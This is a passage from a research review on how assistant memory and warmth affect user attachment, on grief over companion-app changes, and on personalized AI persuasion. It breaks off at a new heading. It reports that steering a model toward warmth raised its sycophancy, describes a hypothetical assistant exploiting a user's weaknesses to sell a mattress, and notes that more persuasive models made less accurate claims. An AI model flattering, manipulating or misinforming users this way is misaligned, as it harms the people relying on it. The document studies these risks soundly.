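People can also come to depend on an assistant because they have grown fond of it. Researchers measure this emotional bond, called attachment, by how sad people feel when conversations end, for instance, or how much they want to continue them. A user who would miss her assistant may keep consulting it even after she has caught its mistakes. In a large trial that varied memory and warmth separately, warmth had a clear effect on attachment and memory had little, even though memory seems a likely cause because people rarely grow close to someone who forgets them.

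### Varying warmth, topic and memory separately

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) describes a four-week study by researchers mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

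The researchers randomly assigned how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship, whether people discussed their own lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They could therefore test memory separately from warmth, unlike in the study of Laura, the exercise adviser, whose friendly version had both a memory and a warmer manner.

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 999 had a chatbot with memory and 997 had one without. GPT-4o summarised each conversation, noting facts about the person, their preferences and feelings, the advice they had received and anything the chatbot had said about itself. From the second day on, the chatbot with memory received these summaries and an instruction to use them. The other chatbot started afresh each time. About 91% of participants stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

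### How a steering vector sets the dose

Researchers can make a chatbot friendlier by telling it to be friendly, but this gives only rough control, and users can undo it by asking for a different style. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal workings with steering vectors. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the numbers at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

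To find the right vector, the team generated about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was relationship-seeking, for example through humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience or interest in the bond with the user, and the other was impersonal. The team then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made impersonal ones more likely.

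The layer passes on *h* + λ*v*, where *h* stands for the model's own numbers, *v* is the vector, and the multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged, 1 adds the full vector, and −1 subtracts it. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering dose rose, and its answers stayed coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given their manner by written instructions moved by about four points.

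However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. The warm chatbots therefore probably agreed with people more, which may explain some of their effects.

### People noticed the memory, but it changed little

Every week, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations. The average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without, so a failure to notice the memory doesn't explain why it had no effect.

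The table shows how each feature changed people's ratings, in points out of 100. "Warm" covers the two positive doses and "cold" the two negative ones. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Rating | Warm rather than cold | Personal topics rather than politics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 | +2.98 |
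| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 | +4.53 |
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55* | no effect* |
| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 | no effect* |
| Helpful | +0.22* | −4.34 | no effect* |

Memory also made no difference to people's emotional or social health after a month. Kirk and colleagues report that warmth and topic affected attachment, but they don't single out any effect of memory. They describe memory's effects overall as mostly null, with improvements in some markers of how people related to the chatbot.

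The two shifts in the table are small. The plausible range for the shift towards "friend" is 0.47 to 5.50 points, and on average people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. People rated how conscious AI assistants in general seem, so a month with one chatbot that remembered them slightly changed how they saw other assistants too. Warmth also raised people's belief that AI really is conscious, by 4.93 points, but the researchers mention no such effect of memory.

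The columns compare changes of different sizes. Memory was either fully on or fully off, while going from cold to warm covers a wide range of behaviour. Few people will ever use an assistant as distant as the coldest version. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at a dose of 0.28.

The trial could have detected a modest effect of memory. The margin of error for the effect of topic was about 2.3 points on the measure of feeling understood, and the memory groups were the same size as the topic groups. If the margin for memory was similar, then before correction for multiple tests, a true effect of 4 points would have had roughly a 90% chance of reaching significance, and a true effect of 2 points about a 40% chance.

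### People liked the warm chatbot less but missed it more

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised all four weekly self-reported measures of attachment. They increased perceived understanding by 10.34 points, separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) by 6.04, reliance by 2.71 and comfort with sharing personal thoughts by 2.47.

"Reliance" here combines responses to two questionnaire statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or advice. Topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.61 points higher than those who debated policy, perhaps because policy debates produce little advice that people can act on. The researchers also tried to influence participants each week, for instance by having the chatbot discuss donating part of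 a £5 bonus to charity, but are publishing those results separately.

On the first day, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the warm chatbots and rose for the cold ones. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with warm chatbots, even though people felt less and less understood.

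Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking (how pleasant something is) and wanting (the urge to continue it), a distinction from addiction research. They fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress. Liking fell while distress rose for 23% of participants, which they call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discuss personal topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

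The label sounds more serious than the measure. It depends on the direction of the two lines, so a participant who found the chats slightly duller and was a little sorry to see the study end could qualify. Distress rose for 68% of participants, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Comparing the warm and cold groups is still informative because the study ended for both. The study tested whether warmth, topic or the two combined caused this pattern, but it did not test memory.

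The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. 44% said goodbye, even though it took extra time for no extra pay. The rate was highest with a moderately warm chatbot but also high with the coldest one, so warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average.

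A dose of 0.5 also produced the most attachment and, later, the most interest in AI companionship. At a dose of 1, people seem to have found the chatbot's displays of emotion off-putting. The typical 2025 model was therefore closer to the dose that produced the most attachment than to either extreme.

### Why a warm chatbot seems to remember

Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher on the question about remembering than those with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues call this an illusion of personalization. Most of us hear a warm, concerned tone mainly from people who know us, so a chatbot that asks how we are coping may seem to remember what we have been through. A chatbot without memory can also refer to something we said earlier in the same conversation, which may feel much like remembering it from a previous one.

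The researchers suggest that this illusion may explain why memory had so little effect, since some people whose chatbot had no memory already felt remembered. But the illusion can explain only part of the result, because real memory still raised the rating by about 51 points. If feeling remembered were what makes people attached, memory should have increased attachment much more than warmth did, so warmth must work mostly in some other way. The illusion should also be weakest with cold chatbots, so memory should matter most there. The researchers' statistical model could detect such a difference, but they don't discuss a result for it.

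*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, also suggests that feeling remembered depends on more than memory. In the study, 24 university students talked to InteLLA, a voice agent running on GPT-4o-mini, in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. InteLLA searched earlier conversations before each reply and opened every session after the first with something from the previous one. After each session, participants rated how familiar the agent felt, how comfortable they were confiding in it, how well it remembered them, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it.

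Although the memory system was the same throughout, people's sense of being remembered fell sharply in 24 of the 202 steps from one session to the next and rose sharply in 29. It tended to be higher when people had enjoyed the session, found the agent familiar and felt comfortable confiding in it. Sumida and colleagues conclude that feeling remembered is partly a judgement about the relationship.

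The study's questionnaire makes that conclusion more likely. It measures "perceived memory" by averaging people's ratings of two statements, that the agent remembers past conversations and that it "understands me". Someone who gets on well with the agent will probably agree with the second statement, whatever the agent has recalled.

Feeling remembered was followed by more comfort with confiding in the next session (coefficient 0.165), and people enjoyed sessions more when they felt that comfort (0.497). A coefficient of 0 means no link, and 1 means that a one-unit rise in one rating goes with a one-unit rise in the other. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a small indirect effect of 0.082. After adjustment for comfort with confiding, feeling remembered had almost no direct link with later enjoyment (0.005).

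This is the order that social penetration theory predicts, and comfort with confiding was the only rating of the five that grew reliably over the ten sessions. But every participant used the agent with memory, so the study shows only an association. People also rated confiding and enjoyment on the same questionnaire, and a good mood that day could have raised both.

The interviews suggest how a memory lapse might discourage attachment. One student said that InteLLA forgot their cat's name and repeated questions. After that, the student treated the conversations as language practice and stopped trying to build a relationship. To another student, simply hearing their own name made a session feel like a continuation of the day before.

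### Two studies that didn't vary memory

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* reports a 14-day study of PAIR, a companion agent that helped 19 adults deal with everyday emotions in 1,093 sessions. At the end, participants rated it an average of 5.37 out of 7 for getting to know them over time. One was surprised that it recalled a small thing they had mentioned only once, a week or two before. Another had started going to a café after work instead of straight home, and PAIR later brought this up as a good change.

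But 12 of the 19 also found that PAIR had forgotten something, and nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they had given up correcting it. This was partly because PAIR kept a summary of at most 150 words and updated it only after the evening session. When one participant came back to talk about a presentation they had discussed earlier the same day, PAIR no longer had the context. Others had the opposite problem, where PAIR treated an event from three days earlier as current, or mistook something they did occasionally for a habit because they had mentioned it at the start.

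So people can feel increasingly well known by an assistant that often forgets. It is unclear whether participants also grew attached. They didn't use PAIR more often over time, but the study scheduled daily check-ins and paid people based on how many days they completed, which would hide most changes in how much they wanted to talk. Also, no one used a version without memory.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The voices and conversation tasks that participants were assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

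The researchers neither required nor forbade memory, so the trial did not directly test its effects. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), suggests that a future study could require or forbid memory and custom instructions, which it describes as a key way for people to fit ChatGPT to their preferences. It also warns that 28 days may be too short for emotional well-being to change measurably.

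### Does memory matter little, or did it have too little time?

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives good reason to think that memory matters little, at least in the first month. Participants noticed the memory, and the measures could detect a change within four weeks, since warmth and topic changed attachment in the same people over that time. Some effects also grew from week to week. For example, the difference in reliance between personal and political conversations rose from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. If memory works by building up, its effect should have begun to grow too, but the paper describes no such trend. In the DeepMind trial, closeness also rose at much the same rate with and without memory.

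On the other hand, twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total only two or three hours. Many people spend that long with an assistant in a week, and a month of short chats gives it little to remember. The trial could also easily miss a slow effect. If memory added half a point of attachment every week, the gap between the groups would be 2 points after four weeks and would average 1.25 points over the four weekly questionnaires. The trial would detect a difference that small only about one time in five. If the growth continued for a year, the gap would reach 26 points, nearly twice the largest effect of warmth in the table. But the growth might well stop sooner, since the appeal of the warm chatbots faded within a month.

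Half of the participants whose chatbot had memory spent the month debating policy with it. Remembering someone's views on housing gives a chatbot less to build a bond with than remembering their divorce. If memory increased attachment by 4 points in personal conversations and not at all in political ones, the average effect would be 2 points, which the trial would have less than a 50% chance of detecting. The main statistical model has no term that allows memory's effect to differ between the two kinds of conversation.

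Participants in the trial were paid and were supposed to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so memory had little chance to affect how much they used it. This may have hidden a more important effect. In ordinary life, people can stop using an assistant whenever they like, and memory might make them return more often or discourage them from switching to a competitor. They could then grow attached through the extra hours of use, even if memory added nothing to any single conversation. The accounts of committed users of companion apps, by contrast, come from people who chose to return, often for years.

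Longer studies haven't tested memory specifically. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days didn't significantly affect people's social health or relationships. Memory alone probably wouldn't have a measurable effect in that time if the whole chatbot didn't, though this reasoning applies more to well-being than to attachment.

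*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, and people who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more. A four-week trial would miss links that take a year to appear. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, with or without memory, so we can't tell whether being remembered played any part.

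## What do users of companion apps show about memory and its loss?

Unlike the trial participants, users of companion apps come back by choice. A companion app mainly offers a continuing social or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Two well-known ones are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users designed.

Users of companion apps can show what long, intimate use is like and how people react when a chatbot they care about forgets them or changes. They are less helpful for finding causes, because they chose the app themselves and researchers did not vary its memory.

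### Growing close to a chatbot that forgets

Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users for a 2021 study and followed 25 users for 12 weeks in a 2022 study. Wu (2026) summarises both in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Users valued a chatbot that seemed to accept and understand them without judging. Their relationships with it mostly formed gradually, roughly as social penetration theory predicts, but users varied widely in how much they disclosed. Pentina and colleagues (2023) described how such chatbots adapt their displays of empathy, affection and humour to what each user likes and discloses.

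Users formed these bonds even though Replika had a poor memory. According to *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), the app kept a "memory bank" of summarised conversations, but users often had to remind it of their hobbies or even their names. Some were amused, like the person whose Replika had noted "You are a human". Forgetting hurt more when people wanted a closer relationship, and some blamed themselves for not trying hard enough. Attachment evidently does not require a good memory, which fits the small effect of memory in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

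Users of companion apps say that memory matters to them. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users aged 18 to 44, most of whom mainly used Replika. Many told their companion more over time, which they attributed partly to its memory and partly to its emotional tone and constant availability. Being remembered made them feel heard, and some shared more than they had intended. Several worried more that the company would lose their data than that it would collect too much. Many still protected their privacy by giving false names or refusing to share photos.

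Participants were more guarded with general assistants than with their companions. One called ChatGPT "the very intelligent box that I put information into". Participants attributed the difference to the companions' personality as well as their memory. But the interviews took place in February 2025, shortly before ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, so the gap in memory has probably narrowed since.

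Users don't always welcome more memory. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), companion users said that a character felt more like a real person when it remembered things unprompted. But one companion abandoned a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe the user's fear of thunder, which it had remembered correctly from earlier but brought up at the wrong moment.

### Are companion users worse off?

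In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, half of them for over a year. 237 of the participants also donated chats, totaling 464,687 messages. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most.

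People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the others (a coefficient of −0.48), a gap about as large as the one between single people and people with a partner. The coefficient shrank to −0.22 in a model that accounted for how many close friends and relatives people had, but not for how intensely they used chatbots. The estimate depends a good deal on which other factors the model includes.

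The researchers report that the gap was wider among intensive users. More intensive use went with higher well-being among people whose main reason for use wasn't companionship (0.30), but it made practically no difference among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The wider gap therefore doesn't seem to mean that heavy use made companionship more harmful.

More worryingly, companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Neither pattern was reliable when the researchers identified companionship use from how people described their relationships with chatbots instead of their stated main reason for using them.

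People may also turn to a companion because they are already unhappy, and confide more because they have more to confide. The chats are consistent with this, since 61% of the highly disclosing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship, as we would expect if loneliness leads to use.

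The survey measured everyone only once, so it doesn't show how these people would have felt without the app. Stanford (2026), reporting the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, wrote that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", which may be true but can't be established by a one-time survey.

Many users say that companions help them. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and one that found causal evidence of reduced loneliness. SMU's *Romancing AI love machine* describes a systematic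 review that also lists enjoyment and personal development as benefits.

Surveys of current users probably overstate the benefits, because people who got nothing out of the app have mostly left.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research covering two years, which suggests that companions can comfort people at first but later draw them away from human relationships. In Aalto University's piece of the same title, one of the researchers stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

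### The companion that turned cold

If people are attached to a companion, they should grieve when they lose it. Luka, the company that makes Replika, unintentionally tested this in February 2023 when it removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, for users everywhere. Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. After the removal, companions that used to flirt back replied "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

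De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. After the change, negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 40, the writer linked the sadness to losing their Replika entirely, as if the remaining companion were somebody else.

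The number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. Some people were clearly grieving, but many were also angry customers who had paid for a feature and lost it.

To separate the two, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. In one version, the companion became cold and rejected them but otherwise thought and acted as before. In the other, it didn't change. On a scale from 0 to 100, people expected to mourn the original companion much more after the cold update (51 against 8). If they could return to the old version, the score for the cold update fell to 39.

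Even improvements could cause a sense of loss. In a similar experiment, users who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language expected to mourn slightly more than those who imagined no change (21 versus 14). When they imagined it could also love hundreds of other users at once, expected mourning was 40. Imagined grief may be stronger or weaker than real grief, but the experiments show that people can feel they are losing a companion without losing any feature they paid for.

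### The companion that forgot

The best-documented case of lost memory dates from December 2020, when a Replika update erased the history that companions had built up with their users. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 Reddit posts and comments from 2017 to the end of 2020. They found that posting tripled in the weeks after the update, and described the reaction as grief resembling bereavement.

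The researchers assigned 866 records to a category for lost progress, which they describe as arguably the most distressing per incident. However, these records had an average sentiment score of +0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly more positive than the +0.035 for complaints about crashes and login failures. Many users also couldn't reach their companion after the update, so some of the extra posts must have been about that.

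The researchers reject the explanation that these were simply dissatisfied customers, partly because complaints containing intimate language were more positive than other complaints. They take this as a sign that people loved their companion and mourned its failure at the same time. But words such as "love" and "best friend" raise a sentiment score by themselves, so the difference is weak evidence. The program that sorted the posts also searched for phrases such as "I love", which people write about apps as well as companions.

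The descriptions of individual posts are more convincing. Some companions forgot the name of a user's partner or kept asking about relatives who had died, which can be painful even for someone who isn't in love with a chatbot.

### The model that went away

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model rather than a companion app. It remained the default for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

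Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not reliably more likely to express grief. Users' objection to having the decision forced on them therefore seems to have been partly separate from their grief at losing a companion.

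Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers. Only 11% mentioned personalized support or shared history, the category that includes memory. This may understate the role of memory, because each post could count towards at most two reasons and "continuity" may include being remembered. Of the posts that mentioned personalized support or shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship.

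The posts in both studies came from people upset enough to use a protest hashtag. The 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each. The percentages describe protest posts, so we can't use them to estimate how many of ChatGPT's users were attached to it.

### Did people miss the memory or the personality?

ChatGPT stores its notes about users outside the model, so replacing GPT-4o didn't erase them. GPT-5 could still receive the same notes, so lost memory doesn't easily explain the grief of users who complained that the new model felt like a stranger.

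| Event | Stored history | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, December 2020 | Erased | Disrupted, and some users could not connect |
| Replika, February 2023 | No reported loss | Companions refused erotic roleplay |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | Kept | A new model with a different manner |

The two later events show that a change in behaviour can cause grief even when the history survives. The 2020 update can't show whether losing the history alone causes grief, because Replika's accumulated data also shaped how each companion talked. Users who lost months of training also lost some of their companion's personality.

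De Freitas and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people saw a change in someone's morals or personality as a bigger threat to that person's identity than a loss of memories. The same pattern appeared when people judged relatives with neurodegenerative diseases. If it also applies to chatbots, users should grieve less when a companion forgets them but stays warm than when it remembers everything but turns cold. The team didn't include memory loss among its imagined updates, though it would be easy to add.

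Memory and personality can be hard to separate in practice. A nickname or a running joke is part of how a companion talks, and it disappears if the companion's saved notes are lost. Some users have rebuilt a personality from text. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, describes one person who grieved because their companion was nothing like itself on GPT-5, and another who had recreated theirs by writing instructions for a custom version of ChatGPT.

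Whether a companion moved to another service feels like the same one seems to depend on what people think it is. According to Lai's summary of a 2024 study by Banks, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to bring their companion back on another service, while others thought of their companion as inseparable from the app and mourned the shutdown as a death. Moving memories between services, as Gemini's import tool allows, would presumably help only the first group.

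### Is it attachment at all?

The psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo argue that researchers use words like "attachment" and "addiction" too loosely. In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none establishes true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan explains that the standard they used comes from attachment theory, in which a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Enjoying a chatbot's company every evening or calling it a friend doesn't meet this standard.

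Their case is strong. Forums attract the most devoted users, and people write there for an audience. Customers complain when any product they like gets worse, and they may use the language of bereavement to make a company listen. Heavy use alone isn't addiction, which also involves signs such as losing control of the habit or continuing despite real harm. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions to Replika's 2023 change to withdrawal symptoms, but notes that this may not be a diagnosable condition. Grief after a breakup can also look like withdrawal, and we don't usually call the relationship an addiction.

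In one study, Replika users distinguished between mourning and disappointment, and Replika stood out only on mourning. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 users to imagine that various things they used or loved had ceased to exist. The users expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of Replika as by the loss of their favourite app (75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite brand, though less than a pet (64, compared with 47 and 75). These were committed users, however. The researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive, and nearly half saw their Replika as a partner.

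The review is also limited because it covers very different technologies, from physical robots to scripted chatbots, and because its selection of studies had to be reconstructed after the original search records were lost. More importantly, people could still be attached even if studies haven't proved it. Some companion users clearly seek comfort from a chatbot and suffer when it changes, which are two of the four signs of attachment. There is much less evidence that the chatbot gives them a secure base for other parts of their lives, which may matter most for whether the bond is good for them.

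### What carries over to ordinary assistants

Most people feel less close to a general assistant than companion app users feel to their companions. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users rated their companion as closer than a close friend, but not as close as a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, according to a summary from Harvard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika's 2023 change provoked more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5 did.

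The difference may come partly from what the products record. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found that companions and assistants use the same memory mechanisms but tend to record different things. Assistants focus on what helps them continue with the user's tasks, whereas companions more often keep a history of the relationship. One companion, Miru, has instructions to attend to the user's emotional triggers and growing familiarity.

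But the reaction to GPT-4o's removal shows that some people treat an ordinary assistant as a companion, perhaps without having meant to. On Character.AI, 47% of users whose main reason wasn't companionship still described their chatbot in companionship terms. Some people who consult an assistant about work may start to confide in it when their marriage is in trouble, particularly if it already has the background.

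None of these studies tested whether people who loved their companion accepted more of its wrong answers or checked it less, and someone can love a chatbot without trusting its answers. The interviews do suggest that people who fear losing their shared history have a reason to stay with a product even when another would give them better advice.

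## Does knowing a person make an assistant better at manipulating them?

A company could exploit a user's fear of losing her history with a chatbot, or exploit what its assistant has stored about her. It is hard to tell how much an assistant's memory adds to this danger, because most experiments on personalized influence have tested open persuasion rather than manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process, for instance by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness such as loneliness.

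Suppose a company tells its assistant to sell an expensive mattress to a user with a bad back. If the assistant has a note about her back, it can choose the argument most likely to persuade her. A year of good restaurant tips may have made her more willing to trust its advice. If she often writes to it late at night, anxious because she can't sleep, it could make the offer then.

Memory might therefore make an assistant more persuasive in three ways: by helping it choose arguments that fit the person, by increasing the person's trust in it, or by revealing the person's weaknesses. Only exploiting a weakness is manipulative in itself. If an assistant recommends a mattress because it suits a user's back, for example, that may be true, and she can weigh the argument like any other.

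### Do tailored arguments persuade more?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

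With the facts, GPT-4's odds of winning more agreement were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without them. Without the facts, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The facts therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.81 / 1.22, p = 0.04), which is the comparison relevant to memory. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

Only 150 people debated the informed GPT-4, so the estimate is imprecise. Based on the p-value, the true increase could plausibly be anything from 2% to more than 100%. In all the other kinds of debate, people tended to become more convinced of the side they had been given, so tailoring may have worked partly by preventing this.

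In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT and an earlier model to write adverts and political appeals for people with particular personalities and values. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant. In one experiment, telling some participants that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

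Most of these experiments compared messages written for different kinds of people. If extraverts rate the extravert's iPhone advert half a point above the introvert's, the first may appeal to them more than an ordinary advert would, or the second may appeal to them less. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation. People in that study found real political adverts more persuasive when the wording suited how open they were to new experiences, but the study compared closer matches with poorer ones and had no neutral advert as a baseline. A company that wants to know whether its customers' data are worth using needs to compare a tailored advert with an ordinary one.

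Matz and colleagues compared tailored adverts with generic ones only in their last experiment. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and had ChatGPT write adverts tailored to each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one (p = 0.037). When the researchers compared each person's answers to both adverts, the difference was only $58. For Nike trainers, neither comparison showed a reliable gain. Participants only said what they would pay, which can differ from what people actually spend.

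The largest test gives the smallest estimate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues, 707 in all. Some models received the person's opinion and their reasons for it, and the researchers trained others on this kind of information plus nine facts about each person, such as age and party. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version of it added more than 1 point.

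Other changes increased persuasion much more than tailoring did. A model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The team also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, which added 2.3 points for openly available models. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so the effect of tailoring was about the same size as the gain associated with one or two more claims.

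The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. False claims that people can't easily check are closer to manipulation than a well-chosen argument is, and a model can make them without knowing anything about the user.

| | Salvi and colleagues | Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Six demographic facts | One personality trait | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts |
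| What people received | A short, formal debate | A short advert | A conversation of up to ten turns |
| Gain over an untailored version | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement | $117 for a trip, no reliable gain for trainers | 0.43 points out of 100 |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing a model that had information about the person with a human who had none. Most of the effects Matz and colleagues found come from comparing messages matched to the person with mismatched ones. The gains are smaller or less certain when the comparison is an untailored message from the same model.

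Some of the remaining difference may come from how much the messages contained besides personalized content. A personality trait can shape an entire short advert. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so a single tailored sentence made up much of its case. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations had room for many facts, and a model given no information about a person could learn what they thought from their replies. If that is the reason, memory should help a persuader most at the start of a conversation, before the user has said much, but none of the three experiments tested this.

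*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that personalization gives a persuader more options, so asking which kind works best is more useful than asking whether it can work at all. A persuader can ignore a useless fact, but models don't always do so. In the flood experiment, references to people's backgrounds didn't make the assistant more persuasive.

### Do people argue back?

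Greater trust in the source could make even an ordinary argument more effective. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that tried to persuade them of the opposite view. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

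The reason seems to be that they saw no point in arguing. Many considered an AI's position fixed, or doubted that it could really hold an opinion. Memory could therefore make an assistant less persuasive. If it recalls last week's objection, people may see it as more open to changing its mind and argue with it more. They might equally see it as an old friend and accept what it says. Nobody has compared the two possibilities, and in the DeepMind trial, memory had no detectable effect on how much bad advice people accepted.

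Assistants can also be persuasive without knowing a person for long. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems out-argued world championship debaters. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Their advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, since the human experts, after coaching, could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

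### Eight weeks of covert argument

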